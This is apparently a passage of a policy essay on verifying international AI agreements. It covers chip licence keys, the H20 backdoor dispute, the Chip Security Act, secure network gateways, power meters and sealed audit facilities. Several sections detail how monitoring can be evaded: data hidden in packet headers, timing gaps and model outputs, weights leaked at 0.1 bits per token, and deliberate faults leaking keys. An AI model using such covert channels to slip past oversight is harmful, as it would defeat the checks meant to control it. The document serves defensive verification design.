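If a licence needs only one rival's signature, each state can license its own chips and the off-switch restrains neither. If it needs both, either state can shut down the other's licensed chips by refusing to sign. A refusal might be a justified response to cheating, a bargaining tactic or the result of an attack on the office that signs the licences, and the state whose chips are stopping may not know which. Fear of retaliation would discourage frivolous refusals, but it would have less effect on a state that needs AI less or has a large stock of older chips that need no licence, because that state would lose less if both sides stopped signing.

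With five keys, neither rival can block licences alone, but the neutral party can side with one against the other. Both rivals would therefore pressure it and spy on it, and they may not find anyone they both consider neutral.

Aarne and Petrie consider extending the existing rules, and falling back on a baseline set, when the parties deadlock over new ones. A similar automatic extension for licences could keep essential services running. The extension would have to be limited, or a state could escape the agreement by provoking and prolonging a disagreement.

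Aarne and Petrie also warn that deliberate flaws in a licence mechanism might let the bloc that built it restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. One of their solutions is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Either side could then force a stop by making its own processor give a different output, as with Cankaya's paired computing systems.

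### The dispute over the H20

Suspicion that a foreign chip contains a hidden off-switch has already caused a diplomatic dispute. Nvidia made the H20 AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted restrictions on its sale, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, PC Gamer reported. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. It demanded documentation, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

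In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, said that the company's chips had none of these features. He argued that they should not have them either, because a built-in switch is a permanent flaw that hostile actors could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US government in 1993 that let the authorities obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

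Neither the accusation nor the denial came with a technical examination that outsiders could check. The regulator did have some reason to ask. Earlier in 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress and former particle physicist, was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. This was evidence that someone could build such a system from existing parts, but not that Nvidia had secretly done so.

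Reber's argument is strong against a secret switch that one government controls, and the takeover of telephone wiretap systems supports it. It is weaker against a published design whose keys several states share. Petrie's blocks avoid a single point of failure on the chip, though the office that holds the keys could still be one. The dispute also suggests that a denial does little to reassure a rival. A Chinese buyer that cannot examine every circuit in an H20 has to rely on Nvidia's denial, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling the chip.

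### What the United States is about to require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December, the last of the congressional leaders whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

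The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, but apparently not an off-switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process or weaken its cybersecurity. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the first requirements, while stronger mechanisms might take about four years. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering. Periodic on-site audits would satisfy the basic requirement, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows the schedule can move anything incriminating off the site before the inspectors arrive. The department could also record the location and user of every exported chip, but would not have to. Rehman wants this record to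 be compulsory because it could help to verify a treaty later, but an attacker would want it too.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes on H100 chips.

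On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software judges location from data about the servers and from signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). An owner who controls a server may be able to falsify its data, so the inspections and delay measurements matter more if the owner is a suspect.

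In 2025 Reber contrasted kill switches with optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers, although it reports on chips and does not disable them. Nvidia will use it to support inspections by the US Commerce Department, and the Act covers chips that leave the United States, so neither the software nor the Act would give a Chinese verifier any information about the chips in American data centres.

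## Collecting evidence with network taps and other external sensors

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still do forbidden work. A verifier can check what the chips in a data centre are doing, without relying on the chips themselves, by surrounding them with its own sensors. The most detailed design, Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device, combines a network tap with equipment that removes hidden messages. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through the device. An operator could still run a secret computation behind it, but would struggle to get the results out, provided that guards and inspectors made sure the results had no other way out of the building.

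### A packet's path through the gateway

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a payload, such as part of a chatbot's answer, and headers, which give the payload's destination and its place in the sequence. A user's request normally arrives encrypted, and a machine at the entrance to the data centre decrypts it. The gateway sits just behind that machine, so it receives readable packets. Answers pass through the gateway on their way out, before the same machine encrypts them.

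Headers are a good place to hide messages. Every connection needs a port number, for example, but it hardly matters which one. An outsider who used port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1 could send one bit with each connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. When the data centre opens the connection, it can typically choose among 28,232 port numbers, enough to convey nearly 15 bits per connection.

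A component called an active warden removes these messages by overwriting every header field that the sender could choose freely. It fills unused padding with zeros. It must use random values for port numbers and for the starting numbers that keep packets in order, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack the connection. The warden keeps a table of the old and new values, about 200 bytes per connection, to translate the replies.

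Whoever chose the random values could hide messages in them, so the two states generate them jointly. Each state has a device that produces a number and sends a commitment to it. Once both devices have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If one device produces 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is. A state could have its device withhold its number to avoid a result it didn't like, but the other state would notice. The devices prepare the numbers in advance to avoid delays, and the warden uses them strictly in order so that no one can pick a convenient one.

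A sender can also hide a message in the gaps between packets. The gateway therefore holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond hold on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, the number of packets in each batch could still convey about 19 bits, and the order in which different users' packets left could convey far more. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both the number of packets per connection and their order. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which is much slower.

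A separate processor hashes the payloads in groups of an agreed size and sends the hashes to the verifier. It ignores the headers, which the warden has changed anyway.

If the groups are too small, the verifier could work out their contents by guessing, as an attacker could with hashed addresses in a chip register. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, 200,000 guesses would be enough to read all the operator's answers. Longer passages are harder to guess, but only some tokens make sense after any given one. With 1,000 plausible choices for each token, a Bitcoin-mining chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could recover a passage of nearly seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together makes the contents too long to guess this way.

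### How each state checks the other's processor

The hash processor belongs to the verifier and handles the operator's readable traffic, so the operator has to know exactly what the processor sends out. A passive fibre splitter divides the processor's output between the verifier and the operator, which can compare the hashes with its own. In the simplest kind of splitter, the manufacturer fuses the cores of two fibres so that some of the light crosses from one to the other.

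The verifier therefore relies on its own processor to produce the hashes, and the operator relies on its own to check them. The only part both have to trust is the splitter, which contains no electronics.

Comparing the bits misses any information carried by other properties of the light. A rigged transmitter could slightly vary the wavelength or timing of its pulses in ways that the operator's receiver does not register. The operator therefore places a converter in the link, which turns the light into electrical signals and then uses its own laser to send the same bits onwards in regular batches. This removes any hidden variation in the original light.

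The operator could use the converter to change the hashes. A second splitter, placed after the converter, therefore returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's processor, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

Data diodes keep links like these one-way. An optical isolator, for example, lets light through in one direction and blocks it in the other. Cankaya suggests making the diode more reliable by giving the sending device a laser but no light detector, and the receiving device a detector but no laser. The operator can also attach splitters on both sides of the diode and watch for light travelling the wrong way. One-way flow matters most on the link that carries the verifier's requests into the audit facility, because a return path there could leak the operator's secrets to the verifier.

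### What an attacker would gain from each part

| Part under the attacker's control | What the attacker gains | What should reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor (verifier attacks) | Readable traffic and a link on which to send it out | The operator's splitter and its own calculation of the hashes |
| Hash processor (operator attacks) | Plausible hashes of invented traffic | A second hash processor from a different supplier |
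| Active warden | Hidden messages in headers, or altered traffic | Splitters before and after the warden, and the agreed random numbers |
| One random-number device | Nothing, unless the other device is predictable | Each state's check of the other's commitments |
| Light converter | The ability to delay, drop or change hashes | The splitter behind the converter |
| Data diode | A return path for secrets | Splitters that pick up light going the wrong way |
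| Fibre splitter | A false or incomplete copy, which hides an attack elsewhere | Physical inspection |

The splitters are the weak point of this arrangement because the other checks depend on them and no other component checks them. Cankaya proposes inspecting them under a microscope and making them easy to replace, so that an inspector can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

Several of the checks also detect an attack only after it has happened. A rigged hash processor could send 256 bits of stolen data in place of one hash. The operator would notice the mismatch, but the verifier might already have the data, and 256 bits are enough for an encryption key. The converter could prevent this by holding each batch until the operator's processor confirmed it, but the operator could then block genuine hashes by claiming they were wrong.

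Cankaya recommends having several very simple processors from separate supply chains hash the same traffic, to guard against an operator that captures the hash processor. He has not settled how the processors should raise the alarm if their hashes differ. The alarm line would be of little use to the verifier if the operator could cut it, but a line that could carry detailed messages would give the verifier another way to take data out.

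### Weaknesses that the gateway adds

The gateway is simplest when traffic is unencrypted, but readable data then pass through a rival's device. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that this changes little at many sites. Traffic within data centres is often unencrypted already, and Google's and Amazon's AI chips, among others, do not encrypt their chip-to-chip links. The change would be much greater at a site that aimed for SL5 and encrypted its internal traffic wherever it could.

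As a partial remedy, the gateway could hash the encrypted payloads while the operator stores the session keys, the temporary keys that protect each connection. The operator would give each key only to the audit facility, and only after the connection had ended. This fails if an enclave creates the keys, hides them from the machine's owner and then discards them. Nvidia is moving towards enclaves that cover more of its internal traffic. The operator could leave the tapped links unencrypted, but would lose some of the enclave's protection. Alternatively, an active tap could sit in the middle of the encrypted connection, but Cankaya expects this to be more complicated, and it would probably put readable data back inside the verifier's device. No proposal fully resolves the conflict with SL5.

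If the operator chooses the session keys freely, it can also hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two states could generate the keys jointly, as they do with the random header values. But both random-number devices handle the finished number, so the verifier's device would hold keys to the operator's live traffic. The operator would have to contain that device as strictly as it contains the hash processor.

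Audits also require the operator to keep what it would otherwise delete. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. At about €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, this would cost some €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of what the data centre costs. The estimate assumes that the operator stores about 200 bytes of overhead with every token, and better storage methods could reduce the amount stored by several orders of magnitude.

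The disks are cheap, but a thief who reached the archive could obtain a year of users' conversations. Storing session keys would also be dangerous. Secure connections normally discard their keys so that nobody can decrypt recorded traffic later. If the company kept them, a spy who had recorded months of traffic could read it by stealing the keys. Cankaya points out that AI companies can protect privacy on unencrypted networks by keeping no logs and erasing data immediately, but a company that has to answer audits cannot do this.

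The operator could reduce the archive by keeping only what it needs to regenerate the traffic, or by agreeing to a shorter storage period. A shorter period would leave the verifier less time to reexamine old records with better software. The proposals otherwise leave the operator to protect the archive, and it has good reason to protect its own secrets but less reason to protect its users' privacy.

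An in-line gateway can also interrupt or alter the traffic it forwards. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 chips produces 50 billion tokens a day, so a day's outage would cost $100,000 at $2 per million tokens. He proposes spare hardware and thinks that taps can be as reliable as ordinary network equipment. Spare hardware helps with accidents but would not stop a verifier that had built the same remote off-switch into every copy. To detect alteration, the operator can put splitters on both sides of the gateway and compare the traffic. This would reveal a changed instruction or training file, though perhaps only after the servers had used it.

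The link to the verifier is vulnerable too, because the operator could drop hashes after they leave the gateway. Cankaya raises a possible defense as a question for specialists. The tap would sign a running summary of all the hashes so far, and if a hash went missing, the next summary would not match the verifier's records. The mismatch would not show who caused the loss, and an operator that extracted the signing key could forge the summaries.

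### Secrets hidden in ordinary answers

The gateway cleans headers but does not change payloads, so an AI model's answers can still carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls a server and hides a model's weights in its normal responses. The defence is to re-execute a sample of the requests. Small rounding differences can change an answer even when the operator is honest, so the check has to tolerate some variation. An attacker can therefore hide data by choosing among the answers that the check would accept.

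Using Rinberg and colleagues' results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token. That is over 200 times less than an unchecked server could send, so auditing would make an existing route for theft much narrower. But a data centre produces a great many tokens. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the remaining channel would carry

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

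At this rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes every chip is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues still consider this by far the largest hole in their design.

The amount of data that can be hidden in a model's output is large enough to matter for detecting forbidden work as well as for preventing theft. Cankaya considers a data centre that produces 100 million tokens a second and secretly uses 0.1 per cent of this output for something else. Sending out the secret answers would take 1.6 to 3.2 million bits a second. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, the data centre could hide 10 million bits a second. The remedy is to make the repeated computation match the original exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that this is possible without slowing the servers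 if the operator records the right details.

Much smaller channels would remain even then. An operator could cut off an answer at a chosen point and blame a hardware fault. A data centre with 200,000 chips might have 96 genuine failures a day, and a similar number of false ones, each conveying about 13 bits, could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough to send the result of a secret calculation if the result is a short number or a yes or no. The verifier could look for suspicious failure rates, or the warden could add fake failures of its own. Incoming messages are harder to control because users can type anything. The design does not limit these messages, so an operator could easily send secret instructions to its machines.

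*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, focuses mainly on data hidden in answers. Its counterpart to the gateway is an "interlock" that commits to encrypted traffic. The verifier later picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A token can carry no hidden information if the computation allows only that token, while a choice between two equally likely tokens can carry one bit. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on how much unexplained information the operator could have sent out.

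This suits a highly secure site better, because an attacker who captured the interlock would get only encrypted data. The operator would still need to link the encrypted traffic to readable inputs and outputs during an audit, so it would have to protect the keys or whatever else made that link possible. The proposal offers three ways to check the computation without revealing it: the operator repeats it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier repeats it inside an enclosure the operator controls, or the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof. The two designs could be combined. An interlock could also clean headers, and an auditor using the Secure Gateway Device could measure unexplained output instead of only recording whether an answer matched.

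### How much of the gateway exists

Most of the parts needed for network taps are already on sale. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices based on reconfigurable chips to copy and timestamp its traffic, and similar chips can hash data at the speeds required. Cankaya also cites the taps that telephone companies use for lawful interception, including one product used by roughly 100 American providers. These are evidence that taps work at scale, but poor evidence that they are secure, given the Athens and Salt Typhoon cases.

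Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch. It handles links of 100 gigabits a second, but is designed for a single owner who trusts it. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden built directly into the circuits of a reconfigurable chip, because such a chip is harder to sabotage in advance. Nobody has built one yet. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their own warden in software, where it processed about 39 megabits a second.

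No one has yet built the complete gateway, with two states' processors checking each other, and the ICML proposal likewise ends with a plan for a prototype. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. For a full-sized data centre, Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site, even with 100 times more traffic than he expects. This estimate excludes the guards and inspections that would stop an operator from running a cable around the gateway, and these could easily cost more than the gateway itself.

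### Sensors closer to the chips

A gateway at the edge of a site provides little evidence about secret work whose results stay inside or fit into a few bits. It also provides no explanation for data that come from another site. A reader of Cankaya's draft asked whether the proposal would rule out training a model across several data centres, then suggested that the verifier could monitor all of them and match the hashes of data leaving one with those of data entering another.

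Taps on the links between chips would give the verifier more information. These links carry too much data to record in full, so Cankaya proposes fitting all of them with optical splitters and using a switch to sample one at random. Because splitters only copy light, the verifier could not use them to insert harmful data into a training run. However, they weaken the signal. Diverting a tenth of the light would probably make links fail measurably more often across a large data centre, and the verifier might then mistake ordinary faults for cheating. Splitters also do not work on copper cables, which connect the chips within many racks. Cankaya thinks a single rack of a coming Nvidia system could use only copper links to train a model comparable to the leading ones of early 2026.

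In a memory challenge, the verifier sends a machine enough incompressible random data to fill its memory, then asks for pieces from random positions and times the replies. A machine that has secretly kept a model in memory has no room for some of the random data, so it must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1 to 2 and reading from a fast disk takes at least 3. With well-tuned equipment, these differences should be larger than random variation in the timing.

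This test reveals little about the operator's work, because the memory contains only the verifier's random data. But the work has to stop while the test runs. Filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. An attacker who controlled the equipment could start a test at a bad moment and erase unsaved work, so the operator would want a veto over the timing. However, the operator must not get enough warning to move hidden data elsewhere.

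The verifier can also ask for some of the data that the operator claims to have in memory during normal work. This is less disruptive but riskier, because the reply might contain part of a model. As with the network tap, the reply would have to stay inside the building, with only its hash going to the verifier. A rigged probe near the servers would still have access to model weights. Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments with memory wiping, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

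### What a power meter can and cannot show

A power meter is much simpler than a network tap. It handles no text or model weights, and the verifier can place it on the supply cable without touching the servers. Every calculation uses energy, so a data centre doing secret work ought to use more electricity than its declared work requires.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work an operator could hide from such a meter. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the most energy-intensive operations tested used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format, since more precise numbers take more energy to process. The values also mattered, and multiplying zeros used the least energy. An operator can therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy it saves for undeclared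 work.

Suppose that the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity. The most that the operator can hide, as a multiple of that capacity, is the smaller of

*h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *c* + *b*  and  (1 − *h*) × *g*

The first expression is the limit set by energy. The energy per operation is between *r*₁ and *r*₂ for declared work and at least *c* for hidden work, and *b* allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power. The second expression is the limit set by time, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor *g* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work.

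For the A100, *r*₁ is 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), *r*₂ is 2.19, *c* is 0.51, *b* is about 0.26 and *g* is 2. With *h* at 0.42, both expressions come to 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the most work the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work uses a format that runs twice as fast.

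This is an upper limit that real programs may not be able to reach. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a cheating run that used exactly as much energy as an honest one, and it hid 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. The true limit for this chip under their assumptions therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The upper limit somewhat understates the meter's usefulness, because its value for *c* comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model, it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Using this figure instead of 0.51 lowers the limit to about 0.40, which means an operator could still devote a substantial part of each machine to secret work.

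The limit falls to 0.059 only if the verifier can also repeat the declared work on similar hardware and knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. The verifier must also be able to assume that the hidden work resembles the language model in the test and that the machine never cools down. Nobody can yet reliably measure a chip's clock speed from outside, and without that measurement, repeating the work barely lowers the limit, which stays at around 1. The figures come from A100s in one cluster, measured by energy counters inside the chips. An external meter would have to account for cooling equipment and losses in the power supply, which would let the operator hide more work.

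Even a perfect electricity meter would not show which model was running or what it was doing, so it could not detect an approved model used for a forbidden purpose. Verifiers would also need other methods to confirm that the declared work took place. The meter is probably most useful as a check on the other sensors. An operator that deceived the network tap would also have to keep its electricity use plausible, and a large undeclared training run on otherwise idle machines would be hard to disguise.

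A meter can leak secrets too. Researchers have inferred the design of AI models from detailed power readings. The operator can limit this by insisting that the meter report only total energy over a long period. This would not change the limits that Kimpson and colleagues calculate, because they use only total energy. But they expect that a verifier with detailed readings could learn more, such as whether the machines were training a model or answering users. They also suggest that an antenna beside the rack might measure the clock speed. The operator would then have to accept another foreign sensor, which could also leak secrets because the magnetic signals from AI chips can reveal a model's design.

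## Auditing secret data inside a sealed facility

In Cankaya's design, only the audit facility examines the requests and answers themselves, so it is the only place where the verifier can learn whether an approved model did forbidden work. It is also the most exposed part of the system, because its computers have to run large models and accept new screening software when the rules change, and some of them belong to the verifier. The network tap handles readable data too, but its hash processor does one fixed job. Cankaya accepts that putting all the complicated work in the facility gives attackers more software to exploit there.

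Random sampling limits how many users' conversations enter the facility, but the whole model still has to enter, because re-running even one short request requires all of its weights. A rival's computer therefore has to hold a copy of them.

Small leaks also matter more in the audit facility. An operator running a secret service on its servers has to send out a lot of data, so the verifier can tolerate minor gaps around those servers. But Cankaya thinks even a few bits leaked from the audit facility could do harm. The facility might fill only three server racks, however, so the operator can guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

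Cankaya leaves open whether every data centre should have its own facility. Separate facilities would keep secret data on site, but each is another place from which data could leak. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send model weights and user data off site.

### One audit, from the challenge to the verdict

The verifier starts an audit by sending a list of hashes into the facility over a one-way link. The operator retrieves the matching traffic, its description of that traffic, the model and the settings the servers used. The operator then sends all of this into the facility through optical fibre, and splitters give every computer system inside an identical copy.

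As in the contract example, each system checks the traffic against the commitment, re-executes the request and screens the conversation for forbidden uses.

If the systems agree, their verdict goes out through the operator's light converter, and both states receive a copy. A verdict of non-compliance could simply identify the suspicious data by its hashes. As with the information barriers for warheads, the inspector learns the result but not the measurement.

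### Three systems that have to agree

Cankaya recommends at least three systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each sits in its own isolated enclosure and has its own hardware, software and suppliers. If the systems shared a component, an attacker could use a single flaw in it to corrupt them all.

Cankaya requires all three systems to agree before anything is released, so the third cannot settle a disagreement between the other two. Under majority voting, an operator that corrupted the third party's system could clear itself of a violation, and a verifier that corrupted it could release a verdict over the operator's objection. Unanimity prevents both, but it lets any one of the three block a verdict. If the two rivals' machines disagree, the third system still gives investigators some evidence of which one is at fault.

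Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers that compare results, but mainly to catch accidental faults. Cankaya also cites SAFER PATH, a research design meant to survive malicious circuits by spreading work over different processors. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it did not test whether using different processors protects against such circuits.

### A small controller and a fast machine

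A state would struggle to make a fast AI chip that it fully trusts, even in its own factories, because the chip and its software are too complicated to check. Cankaya therefore splits each system in two. A small controller holds the evidence, assigns work and makes the comparisons. A fast machine, the executor, runs the model and can use ordinary commercial chips. A third party that makes no AI chips could therefore buy the executor from one of the rivals and build only the controller.

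The controller can be small. TrustGuard, another design Cankaya cites, checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing any output. The checking circuit in its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough for engineers to try to prove mathematically that it works correctly.

The controller sends the executor the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, because the executor could otherwise copy it without doing the calculation. If the result is a long string of numbers, the executor can realistically produce it only by running the model.

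Withholding the answer from the executor takes some care, because the quickest way to check an existing text is to feed all of it through the model in one pass, which gives the executor the words it is supposed to predict. The controller therefore has to compare something else, such as a hash of the model's internal numbers that the operator recorded when it first produced the answer. The operator could try to hide this hash in the settings it supplies, so the controller should accept settings only in a short, fixed format.

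Blinding the executor protects the verifier against false results, but it does not protect the operator's secrets, because the verifier's executor still holds the weights. To protect those secrets, the executor must be connected only to its controller.

### Why the repeated computation has to match exactly

Computers round most of the numbers in an AI model, and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The resulting tiny differences in rounding occasionally change which word a model picks.

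If the check has to tolerate such differences, an operator can hide messages in them, as the gateway's designers found. The differences would also make honest audit systems disagree, which would block their verdicts.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya tested whether the differences are random. On rented Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software, batch size and other conditions stayed the same. Different chips of the same type gave identical results, and the content of the other requests in a batch had no effect. Runs of some models with compressed weights did not match, because their software let parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

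For an exact replay, the operator has to record:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how it divided the model among the chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number, so the record costs the operator almost nothing.

The audit computers do not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In a test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from a real chip. He has not yet extended the program to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models. He also has not shown exact replay of training, where software uses order-dependent addition more often, although developers can choose exact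 alternatives.

Exact replay makes rounding errors useful as evidence. If an operator secretly added requests to a batch, a replay at the declared batch size would often produce different errors from the original run. In Cankaya's tests, however, batch size stopped affecting how models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the errors might not reveal extra requests in those cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also written software that makes results independent of batch size. This simplifies replay but would let an operator hide extra requests, so an agreement might have to forbid the software.

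Cankaya estimates that about three large server processors could repeat 3,200 requests a day, or at least 30 once he allows for the work of imitating another chip's rounding. If 0.1 per cent of the operator's records were false, repeating 3,200 requests would give the verifier a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. But he draws those requests from only 50 batches of 64. If the operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 chances to find one, and its chance of success would fall to about 5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The verifier can avoid this by choosing each request from a different batch.

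### When an exact match is impossible

An exact replay fails if the operator's records are incomplete or the audit computers cannot reproduce its software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tolerates rounding differences that arise without cheating.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method of choosing one, the server adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers all come from a starting number, the seed, so a verifier with the same seed can repeat the choice. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match. Where they differ, the check calculates

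gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the operator's token

using the verifier's own scores. Rounding usually produces small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones more often. The check averages the gaps over many tokens.

In the tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect that a server was using a model compressed to four bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes to the number format took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the verifier's chips differed from the operator's, the standard check missed the smallest changes in one model, such as a slight increase in the randomness of its word choice. Counting rare, large gaps more heavily mostly solved this problem.

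Comparing the model's internal numbers is faster and exposed the compressed model after only two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching numbers don't prove the model generated the text. An operator could write any text, run it through the approved model and record genuine internal numbers. A controller that compares only a hash of these numbers would also miss this, so it needs to check the choice of tokens as well.

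Rinberg and colleagues used the same approach to limit how much data could be hidden in answers. With the seed fixed, only about 2 per cent of tokens left any real choice. Their abstract puts the false alarm rate below 1 in 100, but the paper later gives it as 1 in 10,000. That difference would matter a great deal in a system that screens millions of requests.

They also assume that the checking server is honest and that there are no side channels, which is reasonable for a company inspecting its own servers but not for a state with a rival's computer in the building.

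If the operator chooses the seed, it could leak data even under exact replay. It could try about 1,000 seeds and send the answer whose hash begins with the ten bits it wants to convey. The answer would pass the audit because the model produced it from that seed. The two states could prevent this by generating the seeds jointly, as they do with the random values in packet headers.

Another approach avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the computer's memory. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that gives identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips. In a test with an image model, the software selected the same 65,536-pixel region as the usual version. But the speed tests compare it only with a slower version of itself, not with well-tuned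 commercial software, so they do not show how much speed an operator would lose by switching.

Replay also provides little evidence of how much computing a job needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an operator might overstate how much computing its work used. The results would still be correct, and the operator could use the spare computing for something else.

### How much a deliberate fault can leak

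Under the agreement rule, the verifier's machine can still leak information by causing disagreements on purpose. Cankaya, citing the cryptographers Yen and Joye, says each fault leaks one bit. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 256 faults, which the operator would surely notice.

The leak is much faster if the verifier can see which audit failed. In an example with invented figures, the facility does 10,000 audits a week and the operator tolerates one fault a week. The verifier numbers the audits in the order it requests them, and its rigged machine fails the one whose number encodes the next piece of the key. Choosing one audit from 10,000 conveys log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so the whole key would leak after 20 weeks and 20 faults.

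The table extends the example. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different reports that the machine could cause.

| What the verifier receives | Faults tolerated per report | Bits per report | Time to leak 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly list of failed audits | 3 | 37.3 | 7 weeks |
| Weekly list of failed audits | 1 | 13.3 | 20 weeks |
| Four-weekly list of failed audits | 1 | 15.3 | 68 weeks |
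| Weekly number of failures | 3 | 2 | 128 weeks |
| Weekly number of failures | 1 | 1 | 256 weeks (about 5 years) |
| Four-weekly number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1,024 weeks (about 20 years) |

Reporting only totals helps most, but it requires a limit on the number of failures. Without one, the machine could cause any number of failures from 0 to 10,000, which again conveys 13.3 bits. Less frequent reports slow the leak further. The facility also has to issue reports at fixed times, or the machine could send information by delaying them.

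A verifier that receives only a total cannot tell which record to investigate, and if reports come every four weeks, it might learn of a serious violation almost a month late. The facility could automatically repeat each failed audit before reporting it. This would remove many accidental faults, so the states could agree on a lower limit on faults and treat the remaining ones with more suspicion.

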